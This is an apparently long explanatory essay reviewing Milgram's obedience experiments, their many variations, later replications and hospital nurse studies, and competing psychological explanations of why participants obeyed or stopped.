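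The essay suggested that evolution had succeeded in general. Its author later called it badly written and claimed only that selection can sometimes make an abstract concept into a long-term goal.

Byrnes replied that the senses are involved indirectly. The reward begins with in-person encounters and then spreads to situations the brain represents similarly, including online conversations. This works for other people's feelings because they overlap with one's own, but it could not work for an arbitrary concept, such as the spread of one's genes, that has no such overlap.

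Other readers doubted that evolution had aimed at status at all. One argued that people call whatever humans pursue "status", so humans will always appear to pursue it accurately. He added that learning that some primates show status through grooming gave him no urge to be groomed. Another thought that most people have a loose collection of motives related to status, and that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether those motives aim at it. A footnote in the essay had raised a similar worry, comparing it to drawing a target around an arrow after it has landed.

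A desire for approval and a desire for status predict much the same behaviour in ordinary life, because approval usually brings status. The two accounts differ when it doesn't. People sometimes stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone around them to despise them for it. Byrnes can explain this as pride, since they may be imagining the approval of somebody they admire, who might be dead or fictional. A simple desire for status explains it less well. He also suggests that people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them. If they came to prefer that flattery to their neighbours' respect, it would suggest that they evolved to want approval, and that status was only the usual way to get it.

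## How far did people obey in Milgram's experiments, and what made them stop?

People have an obvious reason to defer to a stronger rival they fear or a skilled teacher they admire. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied how far adults would obey a stranger who told them to hurt someone but had no power to punish them for refusing.

### The procedure

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, through a newspaper advertisement and letters. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers, and they thought they were joining a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told him the money was his whatever happened after he arrived.

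Each man came to the laboratory with what seemed to be another volunteer. The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, explained that scientists knew little about how punishment affects learning, so one man would teach and the other would learn. The two men drew slips for the roles. Both slips were marked "Teacher", and the supposed volunteer was a mild-mannered accountant trained to play the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.

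The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels began with "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were labeled only "XXX". The learner never received any shocks, but the experimenter gave the teacher a real one of 45 volts to make the machine convincing.

The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested whether the learner remembered them. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move one switch higher for the next mistake. The learner's script had about three wrong answers for every right one. In this first version, the teacher never heard the learner's voice. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no further sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

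If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order. He began with "Please continue," then said that the experiment required it, then that it was "absolutely essential" to continue, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. If the teacher gave in but objected again later, the experimenter went back to the first prod. He also had set replies to two common worries. If the teacher asked about injury, he repeated that there would be no permanent damage, and if the teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, he replied that they had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. That was the published procedure, but the recordings show that he often improvised further arguments.

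### The first result

Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average, they expected 1.2 of the 100 to reach 450 volts. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) reached it. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped after 300 volts, four after 315, two after 330, and one each after 345, 360 and 375.

Many of the men were plainly distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed nervously. Asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, they gave an average rating of 13.4 out of 14. Most of them evidently still objected to hurting a man against his will, even though they had obeyed.

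In most later versions, the teacher could hear the learner through the wall. The learner grunted at 75 volts and complained of pain at 120. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, and he kept demanding it. By 270 volts he was screaming. At 300 he refused to answer further questions, and after 330 he made no sound. Hearing him made almost no difference, since 25 of 40 men still continued to the highest shock.

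Milgram added the learner's protests because nearly everyone in his pilot studies went to the end without them, which left too little variation to measure. He adjusted other details too, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites archival research suggesting that he refined the procedure until it produced high rates of obedience. The 65% figure therefore applies to one carefully designed situation, and other situations gave very different results.

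### Changing one condition at a time

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results, checked against his handwritten data sheets. The table lists the main variations and the number of people who went to 450 volts in each.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner pounds on the wall** | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| **Learner's voice comes through the wall** | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
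| **Learner sits in the same room** | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| **Teacher presses the learner's hand onto a shock plate** | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| **Experimenter gives his orders by telephone** | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| **Run-down office in another city, no link to Yale** | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| **Two experimenters disagree** | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| **An ordinary person proposes the shocks** | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| **Two fellow teachers refuse** | 4 of 40 | 10% |
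| **Somebody else presses the switch** | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| **Learner is a friend or relative** | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| **Teacher chooses the voltage** | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's versions, leaving out two in which going on meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pooled versions, 323 (43.6%) went to the end, so most stopped at some point. The pooled figure depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, so it isn't an estimate of how obedient people are in general.

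The last row of the table shows that the orders mattered. When the experimenter let the teachers choose the voltage, the average shock was below 60 volts, too weak for the learner to show any discomfort, and 38 of the 40 teachers never went beyond 150 volts. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram used this result to argue against the theory that the experiment gave people an excuse to release their aggression. Haslam and colleagues found that, of the factors they examined, the lack of an explicit order to increase the shocks reduced obedience the most.

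Small differences between versions may be due to chance. To speed up the work, Milgram trained a second pair of actors, with a gentler experimenter and a tougher-looking learner. With the same script, 26 of 40 people obeyed to the end with the first pair and 20 of 40 with the second, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap was only slightly larger, at 17.5 points, between the shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and the comparable version at Yale, where more people obeyed. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often cite Bridgeport as evidence that an institution's prestige increases obedience. The Bridgeport firm still presented itself as a research company, so the experiment could not show what people would do without any institution behind the orders.

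The effect of distance is more convincing because obedience fell across a series of conditions as the learner came closer. Even so, 12 of 40 people continued when they had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate by force. At the other extreme, 37 of 40 continued when they only had to read out the words while another apparent volunteer gave the shocks. Many of them said the person giving the shocks was responsible.

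### Whose orders counted?

An ordinary person had much less influence than the experimenter, but how he came to give orders also mattered. In the version listed in the table, a telephone call took the experimenter away before he had said which shocks to use. An actor posing as a second volunteer then suggested going up one switch at a time, and only 4 of 20 people followed him to the end. In a less familiar version described by Haslam and colleagues, the experimenter put the actor in charge of choosing the shocks before leaving, and 11 of 20 people went to the end. The difference is uncertain with so few people, but it suggests people may obey somebody with no expertise if an authority has appointed him.

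When people refused to follow the ordinary man, he said he would give the shocks himself. Nearly all of the 16 who saw this protested, and five tried to disconnect the machine or physically restrain him. One lifted him out of his chair and threw him into a corner. In other versions, even people who defied the experimenter usually stayed polite to him.

The experimenter's orders to stop were more effective than his orders to continue. In one version, the learner insisted on going on because a friend had finished the experiment and he did not want to look weak, but all 20 teachers stopped when the experimenter told them to after 150 volts. In another, the experimenter took the learner's place to reassure a nervous volunteer, and at 150 volts demanded to be let out. The volunteer urged the teacher to continue, but again all 20 stopped at once. When two experimenters gave opposite orders at 150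 volts, 18 of 20 teachers stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one gave one more shock. Some kept trying to find out which experimenter was in charge. Haslam and colleagues record 4 of 20 as obedient in this version because they counted a second part of the session, after the disagreement.

Obeying an order to stop is closer to corrigibility than obeying an order to hurt someone. But the order to stop was easy to obey because the teachers had little wish to give painful shocks, and Milgram never told participants to abandon something they valued.

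An experimenter could also lose his authority by taking the learner's place. In one version, two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would stand in for a missing learner. The loser demanded his release at 150 volts, and the other told the teacher to carry on. Although the man in the chair had the same coat and qualifications as before, 13 of 20 teachers obeyed the one still giving orders and went to the end, about the same share as when the learner was an accountant.

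### Obedience at a distance

In the telephone version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person and then left the room. Obedience was about a third as common as when he sat a few feet away. Several people who stayed at the machine gave weaker shocks than they were supposed to, and some assured him over the telephone that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch.

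These people deceived an authority to spare somebody pain, whereas the dogs and chimpanzees that secretly took food did so for their own benefit. But a supervisor who relied on these people's reports would have been misled just as badly. Milgram thought they found secret disobedience easier than an open break. In related sessions, when people refused orders the experimenter gave by telephone, he could often get them to start again by returning in person.

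### Why 150 volts?

People in Milgram's experiments were most likely to refuse to continue at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) found this pattern in all eight of the experiments it combined. Versions with more refusals at 150 volts had less obedience overall, and no other voltage had this relationship. Refusals did not peak again as the learner's expressions of pain grew more desperate.

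Packer concluded that those who stopped believed the learner's right to leave overrode the experimenter's orders. On this view, a groan shows that the shocks hurt, which the experimenter had already admitted. But the learner is a volunteer like the teacher only until he demands to be let out, and anyone who continues after that is shocking him without his consent.

The version in which the learner only pounded on the wall supports this explanation. He had not protested by 150 volts, and nobody stopped there. The first refusals came at 300 volts, when he pounded for the first time and stopped answering. The number on the switch was therefore not what made people stop at 150 volts in the other versions.

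One of Milgram's own variations fits less well with the idea that people stopped out of respect for the right to leave. Before signing the consent form, the learner said that he had a heart problem and would take part only if they let him out when he asked. The teacher heard this, and heard the experimenter grunt as if he agreed. Such an explicit condition should have made many more people stop. About a quarter of those who refused did mention the condition, but 16 of 40 people still went to the end, compared with 20 of 40 in the version Milgram used for comparison, a difference that could easily be chance.

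The learner's pain may still have had an effect, even though disobedience did not peak again after 150 volts. In the version with a heart condition but no agreement about leaving, seven of the 40 people had stopped by 150 volts, seven more stopped at later switches, and 26 reached the end. The people most troubled by the learner's suffering may have been among the first seven. Those who continued had already decided once to overrule his wishes, and would have had to reverse that decision to heed his later demands.

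### Resistance before obeying or quitting

The published figures sort people into those who obeyed and those who defied the experimenter, but a person could do both in one session. *The Perils of Obedience* includes parts of several conversations, one of them with a medical technician whom Milgram calls Gretchen Brandt. When the learner complained, she coolly asked whether she should continue, and went on when told to. After 210 volts she said she was sorry, but she didn't think they should continue. She asked the experimenter to find out whether the learner wanted to go on. When the experimenter told her she had no other choice, she replied that they were there of their own free will, and she gave no more shocks. She later said that she had not felt tense.

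Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about 50, objected far more often. At 180 volts he said he could not stand it and would not kill the learner in the next room. He asked who would take responsibility, and the experimenter said he would take it himself. At 375 volts Prozi stood up and asked the experimenter to check on the learner, who had gone silent. The experimenter refused, and Prozi continued to 450 volts, reading the words faster and faster and still asking whether somebody could look through the door.

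Prozi objected more emotionally than Brandt but mostly asked the experimenter to do something, so the decision was still the experimenter's when he declined. Brandt also began by asking for permission, but she ended by telling him what she would do. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* mentions another participant who broke off, a Dutch immigrant named Jan Rensaleer. When the experimenter told him he had no choice, Rensaleer answered that he did.

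The sociologist Matthew Hollander examined this pattern more systematically in 2015, using recordings of 117 sessions. He identified six ways in which people resisted. They fell silent or hesitated, groaned or swore, laughed, spoke to the learner, questioned the experimenter, or tried to stop the session outright, typically by saying that they could not or would not go on. All six appeared both among people who obeyed to the end and among people who quit. The main difference was that nearly everyone who quit had tried to stop the session outright, compared with fewer than one in five of those who obeyed to the end.

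That contrast is partly true by definition, since it is hard to quit without telling the experimenter. The minority of obedient participants who tried to stop are more informative, because they show that a person could refuse aloud and then be persuaded to continue. Those who quit also tended to start resisting earlier in the session.

Other people resisted without changing the outcome. They touched the switches gingerly, kept the shocks as short as possible or encouraged the learner. One man told his interviewer that he had asserted his humanity by giving the briefest shocks he could. Disapproval, even when voiced, was therefore a poor guide to what people would do, and the voltages they reached did not show how reluctant they were.

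### Later experiments

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment elsewhere. Milgram wrote that obedience was somewhat higher in Princeton, Rome, South Africa, Australia and Munich, where it reached 85%. Ethics committees no longer allow researchers to put volunteers through this much stress, so recent experiments have copied only part of the procedure.

To make the experiment acceptable, Jerry Burger, a psychologist in California, stopped each session at the 150-volt point, once people had heard the learner's first demand for release and either refused or prepared to go on. He chose that point because 79% of those who went past it in Milgram's comparable version had continued to the final shock. A clinical psychologist first screened out anyone who might find the experience harmful, the sample shock was only 15 volts, and Burger's team told people at least three times that they could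 leave and keep their $50.

In Burger's 2009 study, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue after the learner demanded to be released, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men and women behaved much alike, as they had in Milgram's research. In a second version, the participant first watched another teacher refuse to go beyond 90 volts, but 19 of 30 people (63%) were still ready to continue. Milgram had found that rebellious colleagues cut obedience to 10%, but his version had two rebels, and neither refused until the learner had demanded his release. Burger's single rebel gave up while the learner was still only grunting, so people may have thought the rebel squeamish.

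Alan Elms, who had worked on the original experiments, praised Burger's method as a way to restart research. But in *Obedience Lite* he argued that Burger had removed much of the stress, and he doubted that the method reproduced what made Milgram's results so striking. Burger also stopped at 150 volts and had to predict whether participants would have continued. If people today are more willing than in 1961 to change their minds at 200 or 300 volts, his experiment could not detect it.

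*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, published in 2017 by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, describes an experiment in Poland that used only the first ten switches, so the highest level was 150 volts instead of Milgram's 450. PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reports that 90% of the 80 participants reached that level. Refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but Grzyb cautioned in a press release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

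In Milgram's script, the learner demands to be let out only after receiving the 150-volt shock. Someone who presses the tenth switch has not yet heard that demand, whereas Burger waited to see what people did after hearing it. The Polish figure of 90% shows that most people will hurt a protesting stranger when told to, but not how many would go on once he had withdrawn his consent.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used the same ten switches but removed the final demand. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and never taught him. In their experiment, half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes helping the learner memorise pairs of syllables. Of these 40, 31 went on to reach 150 volts, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant,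 but the experimenter had to prod those who had taught more often. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest that teaching made people feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes. It may also have made them like him more, which would fit Milgram's low obedience rate when the learner was a friend or relative.

Researchers can also avoid the ethical problem by using a virtual learner. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, asked 34 people to give shocks to a woman in virtual reality. Everyone knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. All 11 people who communicated with her only by text gave every shock. The 23 who could see and hear her showed physical signs of stress, and six of them stopped early. The experiment supports the idea that a victim's presence discourages obedience. It is weaker evidence of how many people would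 obey, because participants could continue knowing that they were hurting nobody.

### Nurses and an improper order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study of obedience outside the laboratory, among 22 nurses on duty in American hospitals. A man the nurse had never met telephoned the ward, said he was a doctor, and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the order when he arrived. The drug was unfamiliar, and its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such an order by telephone. The pills were in fact harmless.

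An observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient. By then, 21 of the 22 had begun to carry out the order. As with Milgram's experiment, people who only imagined the situation predicted less obedience. When the researchers described it to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

Milgram's telephone orders were far less effective, with only 9 of 40 people obeying to the end. But the nurses had much less reason to refuse. Nobody was screaming, and following a doctor's prescription was an ordinary part of their work. About half of them said afterwards that they had not noticed the excessive dose, so they were not knowingly choosing authority over a patient's safety.

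Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed these conditions in a 1977 study. Nurses received a telephoned order, in the name of a doctor they knew, for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug they knew well. They could also consult their colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the drug as ordered.

The samples are small, but a fall from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18 is far too large to attribute to chance. The cause is less clear. Knowing the drug would have helped the nurses recognise the danger, and talking to a colleague could have confirmed their doubts or made it easier to question the doctor. Rank and Jacobson changed both at once, so their study cannot separate their effects. Eleven years had also passed, and nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors. Most of the nurses did not comply even though they knew the doctor personally, which might have been expected to increase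 obedience.

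## Why did Milgram's participants obey?

The nurses who took orders by telephone could assume that a doctor knew best, but most of Milgram's participants heard a man demand to be let out, and the experimenter could not punish them for refusing to go on. Psychologists have offered four main explanations of why so many continued. The participants may have passed responsibility to the experimenter, believed in the research, doubted that the shocks were real, or given in to coercion that involved no threats.

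### Handing over responsibility

Milgram suggested several explanations in his early papers and settled on one about a decade later, as *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* recounts. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he proposed that people can switch between two ways of functioning. Usually a person acts for his own purposes, and his conscience limits what he does. In the other state, which Milgram called agentic, the person sees himself as an agent carrying out someone else's wishes. He feels responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but not for what the job does to other people.

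Milgram argued that any creature able to live in a hierarchy would need such a switch.

1. Imagine machines that each look after themselves. To share a territory without destroying one another, they need an inhibitor that stops them from harming their own kind. In people, this is conscience.

2. The machines can achieve more if one of them coordinates the others, but only if the others give up some control. Suppose five trams have automatic brakes set at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 miles an hour. If they form a train and each keeps its own setting, the train can go no faster than 10.

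3. A machine that joins a hierarchy must therefore let instructions from above override its own controls, including the inhibitor.

4. Because it must also manage alone, it needs both modes and a way to change between them.

Milgram thought humans had evolved a capacity to obey because organised groups survived better. He compared it to the capacity for language, which is inborn but develops only among other people, and did not consider it a simple instinct. A parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is teaching her a rule about hitting and also to do as she is told. Every other instruction repeats the lesson about doing as she is told, so Milgram expected that lesson to become stronger than any particular moral rule.

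Milgram argued that a person enters the agentic state when he willingly enters a situation where someone seems legitimately in charge and the orders fit the setting. The authority needs no prestige, since people also do what a theatre usher tells them. Several "binding factors" then make it hard to leave. Stopping means admitting that the earlier shocks were wrong, breaking a promise to help, and insulting the experimenter. To show that this last factor is not trivial, Milgram suggested that readers try greeting an eminent old professor with "Good morning, Charlie!"

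Milgram summed up the conflict in a formula. If B is the strength of the binding factors, s the strain of hurting someone, and r whatever relieves that strain, a person obeys as long as

B > s − r

and disobeys when the strain that remains is greater than B. Bringing the learner into the same room increases s, and looking away from him increases r. But nobody measured these quantities separately, so the formula can accommodate almost any result. Milgram also took distress as a sign that a person had only partly entered the agentic state, which means that calm and distressed obedience both fit the theory.

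How participants assigned responsibility is a better test of the agentic state theory. Milgram asked them to divide responsibility for the shocks among the three people involved. Those who had obeyed assigned 38% to the experimenter, 36% to themselves and 25% to the learner. For those who had defied him, the figures were 39%, 48% and 13%. Obedient participants took less responsibility than defiant ones, as the theory predicts, but they assigned the difference to the learner, not the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, reply that participants made these judgements afterwards and may have felt differently during the experiment.

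The evolutionary argument is weaker. Like Lorenz's explanation of wolves' restraint, it relies on a benefit to the group and does not show why an individual who gave up control would leave more offspring than one who only pretended to. A hierarchy also does not require its members to stop judging harm for themselves. A guide dog, for example, lets its handler choose the route but refuses to step in front of a car.

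### What an order does to the sense of agency

People who say they did not feel responsible may only be making excuses. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a measure that is harder to fake. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the gap usually seems shorter if she pressed the key voluntarily than if something else moved her finger. Psychologists treat the shorter perceived gap as a sign that she feels in control of the result.

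Volunteers took turns at a key that could give their partner a real electric shock or take money from her, and they earned more for using it. Sometimes they chose freely whether to harm their partner, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. They then estimated, in milliseconds, the interval between the key press and the tone that followed.

The interval seemed longer when they acted under orders. Caspar and colleagues concluded that such actions "are experienced in some ways as if they were passive", as quoted in Discover's *Milgram Revisited*. In a second experiment, recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggested that it also processed the outcome of an ordered action less.

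This experiment is the best evidence for Milgram's idea that orders change how people experience their own actions. It also avoids the problem of deception, because both volunteers had felt the shocks themselves. But it does not show that the change makes people obey, since it appeared in people who were already carrying out the order. Losing a choice might also weaken the sense of agency when no authority is involved. A later brain-imaging study, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), suggested that activity in the middle of the frontal lobes may help people keep a sense of accountability under orders, which fits a change of degree better than an all-or-nothing one.

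### Serving the experiment

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people follow an authority into doing harm when they identify with it and it presents the harmful acts as virtuous. (Alexander Haslam wrote this paper; Nick Haslam led the synthesis of Milgram's versions.) This account, called engaged followership, contradicts the view that people do harm because they have stopped thinking. On this account, Milgram's participants saw themselves as helping science, which the experimenter represented. The learner, an ordinary member of the public like them, appealed to a rival loyalty, and participants acted on whichever loyalty was stronger.

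Participants' concern for the research explains why quitting was unpleasant even for those who were sure they were right. Milgram wrote that they felt they had ruined the experiment and let the scientist down, which would hardly have troubled people who did not care about his work. Scientific American quotes Jan Rensaleer, who insisted that he did have a choice, as saying he had come because he thought he could help in a research project.

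The experimenter's prods provide a more direct test of whether people simply obeyed orders. The second prod, that the experiment required the teacher to continue, appeals to a shared purpose. The fourth, that he had no other choice, is a plain order. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, the first three prods generally persuaded people to continue, while the fourth always led to refusal. If people simply obeyed orders, the fourth should have been the most effective.

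However, participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so it may have failed because only the most determined people heard it. In 2014 Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving different people different prods. In their online task, people had to choose negative words to describe groups that became steadily more likeable. They continued longer when a prod appealed to science and stopped sooner when it was more like an order. Grzyb and Dolinski object that this task hurt nobody and involved no real pressure from an authority, so its results may have little bearing on what happened in Milgram's laboratory.

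They also offer another explanation for the fourth prod's failure. A polite request from a superior can work as a command, whereas the fourth prod, by telling people they have no choice, breaks a promise that they may leave whenever they like. The point about the broken promise applies better to recent experiments, which make that promise repeatedly, than to Milgram's, in which participants were promised only that they could keep the money.

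Other evidence is mixed. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimate how much a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where these raters expected more identification with the experimenter. But the expert raters expected participants in one of the standard versions to identify more with the learner, and nearly two-thirds of those participants had obeyed to the end. In another experiment that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, people obeyed just as often when the memory test was presented as commercial market research. This counts against the idea that people obeyed out of a special devotion to science, although they may also want to be useful to a company.

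*New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) describes studies that support Haslam and Reicher's account. In these studies, people followed instructions more readily in the name of a "hard" science than a "soft" one. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026) found that identification with the experimenter did not by itself explain who disobeyed to spare another person. Disobedience was also related to how responsible people felt, how authoritarian their attitudes were and how much they valued respect for authority, though these analyses were exploratory.

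### Did they think the shocks were real?

Participants might have kept pressing switches because they guessed that nobody was getting hurt. About a year after the experiments, Milgram sent them a questionnaire asking what they had believed at the time.

| | Defied the experimenter | Obeyed to the end | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully believed the shocks were painful** | 62.5% | 47.9% | 56.1% |
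| **Had some doubts, but thought they probably were** | 22.6% | 25.9% | 24.0% |
| **Not sure** | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| **Had some doubts, and thought they probably weren't** | 7.6% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| **Certain they weren't** | 1.4% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

Milgram counted the first two answers as belief and concluded that the deception had worked on the great majority. In an analysis that Milgram never published, his assistant Taketo Murata compared people who fully believed with everyone else. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues found the analysis in the archive and reported it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur by chance about once in 200 times. The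 data came from 656 questionnaires, according to spiked's *The Nazis were not 'just following orders'* (2020).

The Stream quotes a summary in which Perry said that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. The table implies that about 63% of those who fully believed defied him, compared with about 37% of those who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake. The ratio of these percentages is less than two and a half, so Perry's figure is probably a ratio of odds.

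The same figures show that disbelief does not fully explain obedience. About 37% of those who fully believed they were causing pain still went to 450 volts. Milgram reported that in the version where the teacher could hear the learner through the wall, 60% of the full believers obeyed, almost the same as the 62.5% of all participants. David Rosenhan repeated the experiment and interviewed participants in depth afterwards. Independent judges decided that 60% had been thoroughly convinced, and 85% of those had obeyed to the end.

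The answers also do not prove that doubt caused obedience. Someone who had given every shock could protect his reputation by saying he had seen through the trick, while someone who had refused would look better if he said he had been sure the pain was real. These biases could produce the whole difference between the two groups. Milgram mentions that participants who denied the shocks were painful might still refuse to try a stronger one themselves.

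In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) defend Milgram against the charge that disbelief explains his results. In their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they say that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. This is roughly true only if the first two answers are counted together, which gives 74% for obedient participants and 85% for disobedient ones. They also cite 20 replications and ask why people would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake. But people can be upset by shocks they know are fake, since participants in Slater's virtual-reality experiment showed physical signs of stress even though they knew that nobody was suffering.

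Some participants may have believed in the shocks but not in the danger. A study of 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, which PsyPost described in 2019, found that most obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner was not being harmed. A dishonest authority could lead someone who trusts the experimenter's assurance that the shocks do no permanent damage to do serious harm, but not someone who distrusts him and detects a hoax.

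### When the memory test fell apart

Recordings of Milgram's sessions suggest he was wrong to describe obedient participants as absorbed in their task, reading the words with "exquisite articulation" and working the switches carefully. *From legitimate to illegitimate violence* (David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, Political Psychology, 2026) studied 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment similar to the standard one. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) summarises the findings.

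For every shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps.

1. Read out a question.
2. Say whether the learner's answer was right.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation if a participant skipped a step or carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose. Obedient participants always pressed the switch, but on average they violated the procedure in 48.4% of their sequences, and none followed it correctly from beginning to end. Participants who eventually quit had violated it in 30.6% of their sequences by then, and several had not violated it at all.

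Both groups committed few violations while the learner was fairly quiet and many more once his protests grew louder, and violations remained common after he fell silent. Obedient participants' most frequent violation was reading the next question while he was screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected these lapses or paused the session.

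The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% is not enough evidence that quitters were more careful people, because those who obeyed to the end went through more of the later stages, when violations were common. Suppose every participant broke the rules in 20% of the first ten sequences and 60% of the rest. Someone who completed all 30 would average 47%, and someone who quit after 15 would average 33%, although they behaved identically up to that point. A fair test has to compare them at the same voltages. Obedient participants also had more chances to make at least one mistake because their sessions were longer.

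The violations are still a problem for engaged followership. A person who wanted to advance the study of memory had no reason to ask questions that the learner could not hear. The violations also fit poorly with the functionary in Milgram's theory, who takes pride in doing his job properly. Milgram had noticed that some participants read loudly enough to drown out the protests, and interpreted this as a way to shut out the learner's suffering.

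Kaposi and Sumeghy offer another interpretation. Once the memory test had stopped making sense, the procedure became violence without a scientific purpose, and the experimenter let it continue by saying nothing. The stated rules no longer applied, but participants were still expected to give shocks. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that this worked as coercive control and left people less free to choose than the word "obedience" implies.

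In an article for The Open University, Kaposi gives an example of how this pressure worked. When the learner did not answer, a participant wondered aloud whether he was all right. The experimenter ignored the question but replied politely, "Please continue", and the participant announced 420 volts and pressed the switch. Kaposi adds that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude, which could also explain why telling them they had no choice worked so poorly.

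The recordings cannot show participants' motives. People may have skipped steps because they were anxious, forgetful or trying to shut out the screams, and someone who sincerely wanted to help science could also have skipped them. The recordings also don't show that the experimenter's silence kept people at the machine. To test this, researchers would have to compare sessions in which he corrected mistakes with sessions in which he ignored them.

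### If the authority loses legitimacy

Most of the explanations are compatible. Some participants doubted that the shocks were real and others did not. A man might begin because he wants to help science, continue because he is too embarrassed to stop, and afterwards blame the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that participants gave many different reasons in their interviews. The agentic state and engaged followership do conflict, because a person cannot surrender his judgement and use it to serve a cause at the same moment, but each could be true of different people.

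The accounts make different predictions about what happens when people stop regarding the authority as legitimate.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| **Agentic state** | Obedience ends, though embarrassment may delay this |
| **Engaged followership** | Obedience ends if the authority no longer seems to serve the cause, and people may follow someone else who does |
| **Disbelief** | People who are sure that nobody is suffering have no reason to stop, but those who relied on the authority's assurances do |
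| **Coercion** | Obedience continues for as long as the pressure does |

Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's legitimacy and consistency both affected how many people went to the end. This finding and the low obedience to an ordinary man who proposed the shocks both fit the first two predictions. But Kaposi and Sumeghy's recordings suggest that a task can lose its legitimacy while the person in charge keeps his. People went on giving shocks after the memory test had become senseless, while the experimenter kept his place in the room.

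Milgram contrasted his participants with people who obey a gunman and stop when he leaves. He thought obedience to a legitimate authority would last longer because it comes from an inner sense of commitment. His own telephone experiment fits this view poorly, since far fewer people obeyed once the experimenter had left the room, and some deceived him. Milgram acknowledged that obedience in the laboratory depended heavily on face-to-face contact and surveillance. He guessed that people would need long indoctrination before they obeyed reliably without supervision.

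### Is obedience a form of animal submission?

Milgram began his evolutionary argument with the dominance hierarchies of birds, amphibians and mammals, and noted that human hierarchies rely on symbols while animal hierarchies rely on contests of strength. That difference makes the comparison doubtful. A subordinate wolf or cichlid yields to an animal that can hurt it, but Milgram's experimenter threatened nobody. The experimenter's authority also came from his position, not his personal qualities. Milgram observed that the experimenter would have had no special influence over a participant he met in the street. A beaten mouse, by contrast, avoids the winner wherever they meet.

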